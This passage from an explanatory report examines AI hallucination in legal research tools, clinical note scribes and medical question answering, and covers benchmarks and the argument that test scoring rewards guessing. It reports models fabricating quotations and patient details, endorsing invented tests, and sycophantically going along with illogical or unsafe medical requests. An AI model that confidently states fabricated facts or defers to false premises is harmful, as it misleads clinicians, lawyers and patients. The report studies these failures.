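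All the authorities the judges questioned were real, but three quotations attributed to them were fake. The briefs attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none. The briefs also misdescribed both decisions. In *Washington*, the court upheld an increase that the brief said it had reversed. In *Anthony*, the court rejected an increase because of how the trial court had counted participants. The defendant had admitted to being a supervisor, which the brief denied.

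Howe accepted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the matter, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The judges cited the Stanford study when they warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even if a trusted company sells it. They used "hallucinations" to mean only fictitious cases, and held that citing real cases did not excuse Howe. Casetext, which created CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, had advertised in 2023 that the product "does not make up facts".

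*Farris* shows that a product with access to Westlaw can still contribute invented quotations to a brief. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have prepared with CoCounsel. The opinion also does not reproduce the original draft, so we can't tell whether the search or the writing failed.

### Legal research benchmarks since 2025

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Several now cover legal research, but they mostly measure the overall quality of an answer, so their results are hard to compare with the Stanford figures.

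Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a report in October 2025 comparing AI products with lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists the participants as ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. The evaluators scored accuracy, support from citations and clarity, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

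Vals AI's newer test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), is harder. Models search case law and the web repeatedly, for up to three hours per question, instead of answering from a single search. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points each answer must contain, about nine on average. Another AI model grades the answers, which pass only if they contain every point. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, and three models tied for second with 55.29%.

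Vals AI reports that models often get most of the required points and miss one or two. Many of those misses may be omissions, so a pass rate of 56% does not mean that 44% of the answers contained hallucinations. A model that got each point right 94% of the time, independently, would pass only about 56% of questions with nine or ten points. Sources affect the grade, but the published results do not include a rate for fabricated or misdescribed authority.

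The results offer some evidence on the kind of mistake Lexis+ AI made about *Casey*. The models in that analysis had a pass rate of 27.3% on questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law, close to their overall rate of 28.4%. They did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, at 20.7%. Outdated law, a frequent source of error in 2024, no longer seems to be a special weakness, although the two tests used different questions.

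OpenAI's Astra for Law shows how much retrieval can still contribute. Launched on September 17, 2026, it combines the GPT-6 Astra model with instructions for legal analysis and an index of more than 230 million web addresses, with case law from CourtListener. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, reports that Astra for Law passed 54% of 200 questions from Vals AI's private validation set, against 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search. Because the model was the same, the 15-point gain came from the index and the instructions, though the comparison can't separate their effects. On questions about case law, Astra for Law also found 24% more of the reference cases. That measures whether the search finds the right opinions, but a model can still misread them, as Westlaw's tool did with *Bragg*.

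OpenAI released an update on November 17. Its *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports that the product placed first on Harvey LAB-AA, an evaluation covering 24 areas of law, and describes it as a top performer on Legal Research Bench and on a test of brief writing. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that LAB, the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, sets long assignments and scores each as a pass or a fail. When Vals AI (2026) ran a version of the benchmark in October, GPT-6 Astra without the legal additions passed only 7.08% of the tasks. These scores measure the quality of the finished work, so an assignment can fail because of a missing argument as well as a false citation.

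*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes CoCoBench, a Thomson Reuters benchmark that distinguishes fabricated authorities from claims attributed to the wrong source and grades how serious each misattribution is. Alexander, who is in charge of CoCounsel's reliability, agrees with the Ninth Circuit that misattribution can be more dangerous than a fabricated case. In a review of 50 tasks, lawyers preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40%, but the announcement gives no rate for either kind of citation error.

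Models score much higher on LegalBench, an older academic test, because most of its tasks supply the text to be analysed. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) reports a top score of 88.56%. None of these results gives a hallucination rate for the current Lexis or Westlaw products that could replace the 2024 figures.

| Test | What the main score measures | Fabricated or misdescribed authority |
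|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Accurate, incomplete and hallucinated answers | Counted as hallucination, together with other false statements |
| Vals AI report, 2025 | Accuracy, citations and clarity | Can lower the score for citations |
| Legal Research Bench | Answers that contain every required point | Sources affect the grade, with no separate rate |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Assignments that pass as a whole | Overall quality only |
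| CoCoBench | Lawyers' judgment and automated checks | Classified separately, with no rates in the announcement |
| LegalBench | Accuracy on legal reasoning tasks | Not measured |

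## Errors in AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. More than 40% of Australian doctors now use one, according to a Digital Rights Watch report described in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026). Unlike legal research tools, which have to find their sources and sometimes find the wrong ones, a scribe starts with its source, the conversation, and has little need to recall facts from training. Its typical mistakes are therefore omissions and faithfulness errors, such as recording a symptom nobody mentioned.

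### From speech to note

Some errors begin in the first step, when speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, reports that the clinic's scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Anyone reading the note would notice that. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes in *One note in three* and found an error that a doctor could more easily miss, in which the skin cream Cetraben became the antihistamine cetirizine.

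A language model then turns the transcript into a note, often under four headings known as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. A review of voice technology in healthcare, *For the record*, points out that this step requires judgment about what a record can safely leave out. Consultations include small talk, repetition and changes of mind, so the model has to omit most of what was said, and it sometimes omits something the record needs.

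The model also has to put what remains under the right heading. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote up telephone consultations as though the doctor had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician explained that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the rash. Most notes in a model's training data probably contain an examination section, so the model would be likely to write one even when there was no examination. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as treatment given.

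The doctor is supposed to read the draft, correct it and sign it.

### Thirteen thousand labelled sentences

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured hallucinations and omissions sentence by sentence. They call their method and its software CREOLA, short for Clinical Review of LLMs and AI. They all worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI tool for writing clinical notes, and the first prompts they tested came from that product.

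The consultations came from PriMock, a public collection in which real clinicians talk to actors playing patients. The team ran 18 experiments, most of which changed the prompt or the sequence of steps. Each experiment used 25 consultations, for a total of 450 notes. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature zero.

Fifty doctors labelled the notes, with two doctors per note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

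| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors, as a share of all errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of all transcript sentences, including greetings and other remarks that no note needs, so the notes omitted more than 3.45% of the clinically relevant sentences. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one because omissions were much more common, although Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination was more likely to be major.

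Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% were negations (which contradict a relevant fact), 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%). Errors in the plan are especially risky because they can reach a colleague or the patient as instructions. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the current complaint and 35% the patient's background, including medications and allergies.

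In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 Belgian clinicians checked summaries of 30 discharge letters. The medication section had the most hallucinations, and the clinicians agreed least about it.

The 1.47% figure is an average over good and bad prompts, and it appears to include a batch of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, since 18 experiments of 25 notes each make exactly 450. Readers shouldn't take it as the error rate of any product.

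### What lowered the error counts

The comparisons between experiments are more useful than the average. Each count below covers 25 notes.

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed writing rules (Experiment 3 to 8) | Major: 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts first (Experiment 3 to 5) | Major: 4 to 25 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
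| Refining a fixed output structure (Experiment 6 to 11) | All: 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death". Experiment 8 dropped that warning and gave more specific instructions. The model had to list each drug with its dose and frequency, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, include important negatives such as the absence of fever, and keep symptoms out of the examination findings. It could also mark the status of a problem as "unknown". Several instructions changed at once, so the experiment can't show which helped.

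In Experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This raised every error count, and major hallucinations reached an average of one per note. The reason may be that the second step no longer had access to the conversation, so it could not recover details that the first step had dropped or distorted. Newer models may extract facts more reliably.

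Hallucinations and omissions moved in the same direction in all three comparisons in the table, so cutting hallucinations did not generally raise omissions. Between the original prompt and Experiment 8, however, omissions fell while hallucinations rose slightly, though most of the added hallucinations were minor.

The drop from 4 major hallucinations to 1 is weak evidence of improvement. If each of the five were equally likely to occur in either experiment, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 37.5% of the time. The drop from 61 major omissions to none is too large to dismiss as chance. But the team refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to score them, so the gains may be smaller on new consultations.

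### Grading an error by severity and likelihood

Asgari and colleagues also rated the risk from each kind of error, using a method adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices. The method combines how much harm an error could do with how often it occurs.

An error from Fox and colleagues' audit shows how the grading works. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer when asked about allergies, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. This is a fabrication, and a major error because it could change treatment. The grader then rates the possible harm on a five-level scale (minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic). Doctors give aspirin early in a suspected heart attack, so withholding it could kill the patient, and the death of one patient counts as major harm. The doctors who labelled sentences used "major" differently, for any error that could change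 care.

The next step is to rate the error's likelihood. If it appeared in one of 25 notes, or 4%, its likelihood would be "low", the band between "very low" (under 1%) and "medium" (10% to 60%). A grid then converts "major" harm and "low" likelihood into a risk rating. If the same error could kill several patients, the harm rating would rise to "catastrophic".

The likelihood is the chance that the error appears in the draft, whether or not the doctor would catch it. Also, 25 notes are too few to establish that an error is rare. If a kind of error never appears in 25 notes, its true rate could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

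### Scribes in use

Studies of working AI scribes usually report the share of notes with an error instead of the share of sentences, so their percentages look much higher. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try a scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5% (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Another 9.3% contained something from the conversation that didn't belong in the note or that the scribe attributed to the wrong person.

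The physicians also scored each error from 0 to 5 for potential harm. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that scored 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes or an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain. If the sample was typical, the scribe drafted about 400 notes with errors this serious in two months. The physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and would probably have found more errors with a transcript.

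How many of these errors reached the record depended on how carefully physicians edited the drafts. Among 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some untouched notes may have been correct, since two-thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians, so some were probably checking much less closely than others.

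The patient watchdog Healthwatch England began researching AI scribes after people reported scribe errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. England's health service uses 27 scribes, and the medicines regulator has not classified them as medical devices, so they don't have to pass the tests that devices do.

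Ontario has approved AI scribes that make such errors. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that auditors reviewed tests of 20 approved scribes on simulated consultations. Nine of them invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed.

In a randomised trial of two AI scribes, both made clinically significant errors but also improved some measures of burnout (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). That improvement gives doctors a strong reason to keep using scribes despite the errors.

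### How strictness changes the count

Fox and colleagues describe current products in the most detail. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three AI scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The AI model Claude Opus 5 proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another developer, GPT-5.5, then separately tried to refute each one, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. The remaining 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

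One scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another halved a dose of paracetamol. When a patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The rate falls to 24.8% when errors in names and dates are excluded, which the patient's record would often supply in a real clinic.

The researchers then tested how much the result depended on the strictness of their instruction to the reviewing model. The original instruction told the model to reject any candidate error it could reasonably defend, and the model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of the same candidates. Under a lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0% of that sample. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

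The 31.3% is probably closer to a minimum. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed in with these findings to be genuine. Fox and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

Differences in strictness may also explain why studies disagree about omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. But Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

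### Notes that clinicians write themselves

Whether AI scribes make records worse depends on how accurate the records were before. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. Notes from their own two best prompts had fewer omissions, with 84 in 25 notes (3.4 per note) in Experiment 8 and 54 (2.2 per note) in Experiment 11. They conclude that a carefully engineered model can make fewer errors than a person.

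The study's direct comparison is less favorable to the model. In Experiment 17, clinicians on the study team wrote notes from the transcripts, and these had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. This is better evidence than a figure from another study with different graders, although writing from a transcript differs from writing after seeing a patient.

Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by another scribe vendor that had the opposite result for hallucinations. Graders found them in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Ordinary medical records also contain errors. Campbell (2025) reported in the Guardian that 23% of 1,800 adults surveyed in England had noticed mistakes or missing details in theirs. That figure covers whole records and only the errors patients noticed, so it isn't an error rate for notes. The evidence doesn't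 settle whether an AI scribe's draft is more accurate than an unaided doctor's note, and the answer may differ for hallucinations and omissions.

### Automatic detectors

Since doctors don't always read drafts closely, several groups are building detectors that compare each statement in a note with the source and flag unsupported ones. *AgenticSum* (2026) gives an example in which a patient had been in good health "until 10 days ago", but the summary described "a 10-year-old male". The summary also called a tumor benign, when the source mentioned this only as a possibility and the laboratory result was still pending.

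A detector can also help repair the text. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), the detector marks the unsupported parts of a summary, the model rewrites only those parts, and the detector checks the new version. This repeats until the detector flags nothing or the process reaches a set number of rounds. The paper also uses the detector's feedback to train the model to prefer faithful summaries.

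*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) reports that hallucination detectors designed for general text had trouble with medical conversations, while detectors that checked individual facts did better on naturally occurring errors. In the best recent result that Fox and colleagues cite, a checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in summaries of hospital stays.

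Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms, because hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 93.2% of both hallucinated and sound sentences, and 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, as in the CREOLA study. In 1,000 sentences, it would catch about 14 of the 15 hallucinations but wrongly flag 67 sound sentences, so roughly five in six flags would be false. A doctor would see about two false flags per note and might start to ignore the flags altogether.

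Checking the statements in a note also can't reveal what is missing from it. A detector for omissions has to list the facts in the conversation and decide which ones the note needed. Better input may also reduce omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that received both video and sound during simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Ten of these errors were omissions, and most of the rest were wrong details, such as a different drug or strength.

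### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Hospitals that buy these tools often have to rely on the vendor's own error rates. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", according to a 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General about a settlement with the company. The state's investigation concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

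The announcement gives neither the unit nor the definition of "severe". The claim would also take a great deal of checking to support. If reviewers examine $n$ outputs and find no severe hallucination, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

To show an error rate below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding an error. The CREOLA study, which its authors believed was the largest manual evaluation of its kind, covered 12,999 sentences. Finding no errors in that many sentences would support only a claim of fewer than about 23 per 100,000. Pieces had plenty of output to sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries.

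Under the September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose the accuracy of its products truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understand how much to rely on them. The company denied wrongdoing. According to Legal Newsline, it maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

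## False details planted in patient cases

An AI scribe can write an inaccurate note from an accurate conversation, but sometimes the error is already in the input, because a patient misremembered the name of a test or a doctor copied an old mistake into a new record. In 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai measured how often models treat such errors as true and elaborate on them.

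### One invented detail per case

Physicians on the project designed 300 patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, six models answered questions about the cases, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

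This case, written for this report, shows how the test works. A 58-year-old man has had a fever, a headache and worsening confusion for two days. His sodium is normal, but his serum neurostatin is four times the upper limit. The doctor asks what the results suggest.

| Possible answer | Hallucination? |
|---|---|
| The high neurostatin points to nerve cell injury and supports a diagnosis of encephalitis. Repeat the test in 24 hours. | Yes |
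| Serum neurostatin does not appear to be a recognized test, so check the name with the laboratory. Fever with confusion needs urgent investigation in any case. | No |
| Fever with confusion suggests an infection of the brain and needs urgent investigation. | No |

According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. The third answer does not count as one because it ignores the invented detail, but it leaves the doctor unaware that the record contains an error.

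The first answer makes a factual error about a test that appears in the material the model received. Software that only checks whether the record mentions a high neurostatin would miss the error. The same answer would suit a novelist who had invented the test for a hospital drama and wanted a doctor to explain it convincingly. Fiction depends on building on invented premises, so training a model never to do this would make it worse at writing stories.

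### What one line of warning changed

Without the warning, the six models hallucinated in 66% of their answers on average. With it, they did so in 44%. Medical Economics reports that the worst model, Distilled-DeepSeek, hallucinated in more than 80% of cases without the warning. The best was GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, which went from 53% to 23%. (The article also gives a range for the six models that starts at 50%, which does not fit with the best one scoring 53%.)

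The warning cut GPT-4o's rate by more than half. The average rate for the other five models fell by only about 30%, from about 69% to 48%, assuming every model answered the same number of cases.

In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) then repeated the test on GPT-5. It did worse than GPT-4o, adopting or elaborating on the invented detail in 65% of runs. A single warning prompt cut this rate to 7.67%. The study first appeared as a preprint and, according to the AI company Respan, was published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026.

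| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| Average of the other five models from 2025 | about 69% | about 48% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

If GPT-5 also answered 300 cases once each, the 12-point gap between it and GPT-4o is about three standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. This is surprising because OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made far fewer errors than an older model on ordinary ChatGPT traffic. But a model can become more accurate on ordinary questions while remaining just as likely to accept a false premise. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, so the 65% rate may not hold for its current ones.

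The size of the drop suggests that GPT-5 could usually tell that something was wrong with the detail. A one-sentence warning can't teach a model which laboratory tests exist, but it can change how the model responds to a name it has no information about. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a similar failure, in which models went along with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to object. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy and found that further training on the problem helped.

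The rate might have dropped because a warned model doubts anything unfamiliar. That could include real tests such as serum neurofilament light, a marker of nerve damage with a name much like the invented one. The 7.67% is good evidence that the warning prevents one kind of error, but the cases behind the table all contained a fake detail, so they can't show how often the warning would lead a model to question a genuine test. Measuring that would take a matching set of cases with rare but real findings.

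Reminders also help when models receive unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment in which 20 open-weight models received unsafe clinical instructions and chose between harmful and safe actions. Brief reminders to verify the request or escalate it reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. These percentages aren't comparable with those for planted details, because the experiment tested whether models would refuse an unsafe order, not whether they would doubt a false fact.

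### Why a lower temperature did not help

The Mount Sinai researchers also tried lowering the temperature, which made no real difference. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, and in these cases that answer is usually based on the false detail.

Training data probably explains much of this. In textbooks and case reports, a raised laboratory value is normally followed by an explanation of what it means, and hardly ever by a statement that the test does not exist. A model trained on such text will therefore tend to interpret "serum neurostatin" as it would any other result, and the pressure to be helpful reinforces this tendency.

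A made-up example shows how setting the temperature to zero can leave the average hallucination rate unchanged. In this example, a model either accepts or questions the false detail in each answer. It accepts the detail 90% of the time in 200 of the 300 cases and 20% of the time in the other 100. With random sampling, it will hallucinate in about 180 cases from the first group and 20 from the second, or 200 in total. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it hallucinates in all 200 cases from the first group and none from the second. The total is still 200, but the errors are more predictable.

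Results from repeated runs fit this account. In the experiment Nordqvist describes, researchers compared groups of ten runs under the same conditions. All ten responses fell into the same category in 80.4% of the groups, so random variation decided the outcome in at most a fifth of them, at least at the sampling settings used. In Roig's document tests, lower temperatures even made most models more prone to a similar error.

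Lowering the temperature would therefore give the novelist less variety and still leave the doctor with the same false interpretation. A warning is easier to confine to medical use, because a hospital can add it to its own tool's instructions without changing how the underlying model writes stories for anyone else.

### How closely the cases resemble real questions

Every case in the 2025 experiment contained a false detail, so the 66% hallucination rate applies only to cases that contain one. If one real question in a hundred contained such a detail, the same models would make this error in about 0.7% of answers. Nobody knows the true proportion, but it may not be tiny, since patients often notice mistakes in their records.

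Invented terms are useful to researchers because any answer that explains one must be wrong. But most real errors don't involve invented terms. The scribes that recorded ibuprofen as nifedipine and an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy produced details that are common in medicine but were false for the patient. A model reading the record later could not detect the false allergy, even if instructed to look for errors, unless something else in the record contradicted it. The warning's success on invented terms may therefore overstate how much it would help with errors like these.

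A study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026 came closer to hospital practice. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. One fabricated recommendation was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie* reports that the team also used health discussions from social media and sent more than a million prompts to nine models.

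EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that the models accepted the misinformation in 32% of the original prompts, and that several failed to flag the milk advice as unsafe. That is about half the 2025 average, but the models and the false details were both different. Bad advice may be easier for a model to catch than an invented test such as "serum neurostatin", because the advice conflicts with what the model has learned about treating bleeding, while nothing in the training data contradicts the test.

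The 2025 cases work better as a stress test than as an estimate of everyday risk, and the Mount Sinai team recommends using them that way. Before buying a tool, a hospital could plant a few dozen invented terms in its own test records and quickly learn whether the tool flags them. It could also include some rare real terms to check whether the tool flags those by mistake.

### Step-by-step reasoning and search

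Kim and colleagues tested other remedies on 11 models and seven tasks. Three concern reasoning, and two of those resemble planting a false detail in a patient case. In one, the model receives a randomly chosen answer labelled as correct and has to judge whether it is. In the other, the medical question itself is nonsense. The remaining four test recall of published research, for example by asking for a paper's title from its identification number.

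The simplest remedy was to add "Let's think step by step" to the question, which prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the reductions, which could be large. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, went from 87.6% accuracy to more than 97%, which removed at least three-quarters of its errors.

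Kim and colleagues conclude that written reasoning lets a model check itself. This is plausible, because writing out what a test measures could reveal that the test does not exist. But reasoning can also elaborate on the false premise at greater length. The experiment shows that the added sentence helped, but not which of these happened in a given answer.

The four models with specialized medical training hallucinated more than the seven general ones. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 51.3% for the medical models and 76.6% for the general ones. The medical models included much smaller and older systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. Still, it suggests that hospitals shouldn't assume medical training makes a model safer.

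A reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 had its lowest hallucination score with internet search, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini gained less from it. Search could help expose a planted detail, since a doctor or model that looks up "serum neurostatin" and finds no laboratory offering it has good reason to doubt that the test exists. But a model may also treat a near match as confirmation, as Lexis+ AI did with the fictional Judge Wilgarten.

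Physicians who examined the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. For example, GPT-4o's timeline for a patient with weakness, bruising and teeth that fell out without injury omitted a gastric bypass six years earlier that was crucial to the diagnosis. The three physicians who reviewed the timeline each flagged a different fault. Across all the cases, agreement on the type of hallucination was only 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1, so percentages for causes of error depend heavily on who grades them.

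### What users of these models reported

Between September and December 2024, Kim and colleagues also surveyed 75 people in medicine and research, 70 of whom completed the questionnaire. The largest group of participants was 29 medical researchers or scientists. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians, although the paper's abstract calls the participants clinicians.

According to the abstract, 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations, but the paper's section on the survey puts the number at 37 people, just over half of those who completed it. Hallucinations came up most often in literature reviews, though 15 people mentioned diagnosis and 13 mentioned treatment recommendations. The most common response, reported by 51 people, was to check an outside source.

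The abstract also reports that 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. That percentage matches the 50 out of 59 people who rated the impact of the hallucinations they had encountered at 2 or higher on a five-point scale, where 1 meant no impact. If the figure comes from those ratings, it includes 22 people who rated the impact as low and seven who rated it as high or very high.

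## Scoring models so that they decline to guess

A one-line warning made GPT-5 much less likely to accept an invented laboratory test, so a prompt can make a model hold back. But on most benchmarks, a model scores higher if it guesses than if it declines to answer. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made this argument in a paper that OpenAI released in September 2025. Nature published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

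### Why rare facts produce errors

After its first stage of training, a language model rarely misspells words but often gets people's birthdays wrong. Spelling follows patterns that recur across millions of documents, but nothing else about a person predicts their birthday. A model that never saw the date can therefore only guess, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it would generate it with a probability above a cut-off of one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

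$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$\text{err}$ is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the recognition test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors. $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the text. It is small for a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies.

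The factor of two arises because random errors make up only half of the recognition test. A false statement above the cut-off adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the test error, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. True statements below the cut-off also lead to errors, because a calibrated model must generate statements from below the cut-off about as often as they appear in the training text, and most statements there are false.

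Ignoring abstention for now, a model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each of the 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong, a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the recognition test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as for random guessing.

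The paper estimates how many facts a model has never seen using a method from Alan Turing, which relies on the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals because these appear often in the training text, but a county court's ruling on a flooded flat might appear once or not at all.

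Kalai and colleagues point out that models have often made up references even though most publications appear repeatedly on websites, in CVs and in other papers, so rarity doesn't explain every invented reference. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The same may be true of well-known court cases. If so, looking up a citation will remain safer than relying on a model to recall it.

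The theorem applies to models that imitate their training text, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could make a model more likely to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but developers judge models with tests that reward guessing.

### Why most tests reward guessing

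Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a blank, or "I don't know." A random guess at someone's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average. Under this rule, abstaining never scores higher than guessing, however unsure the model is.

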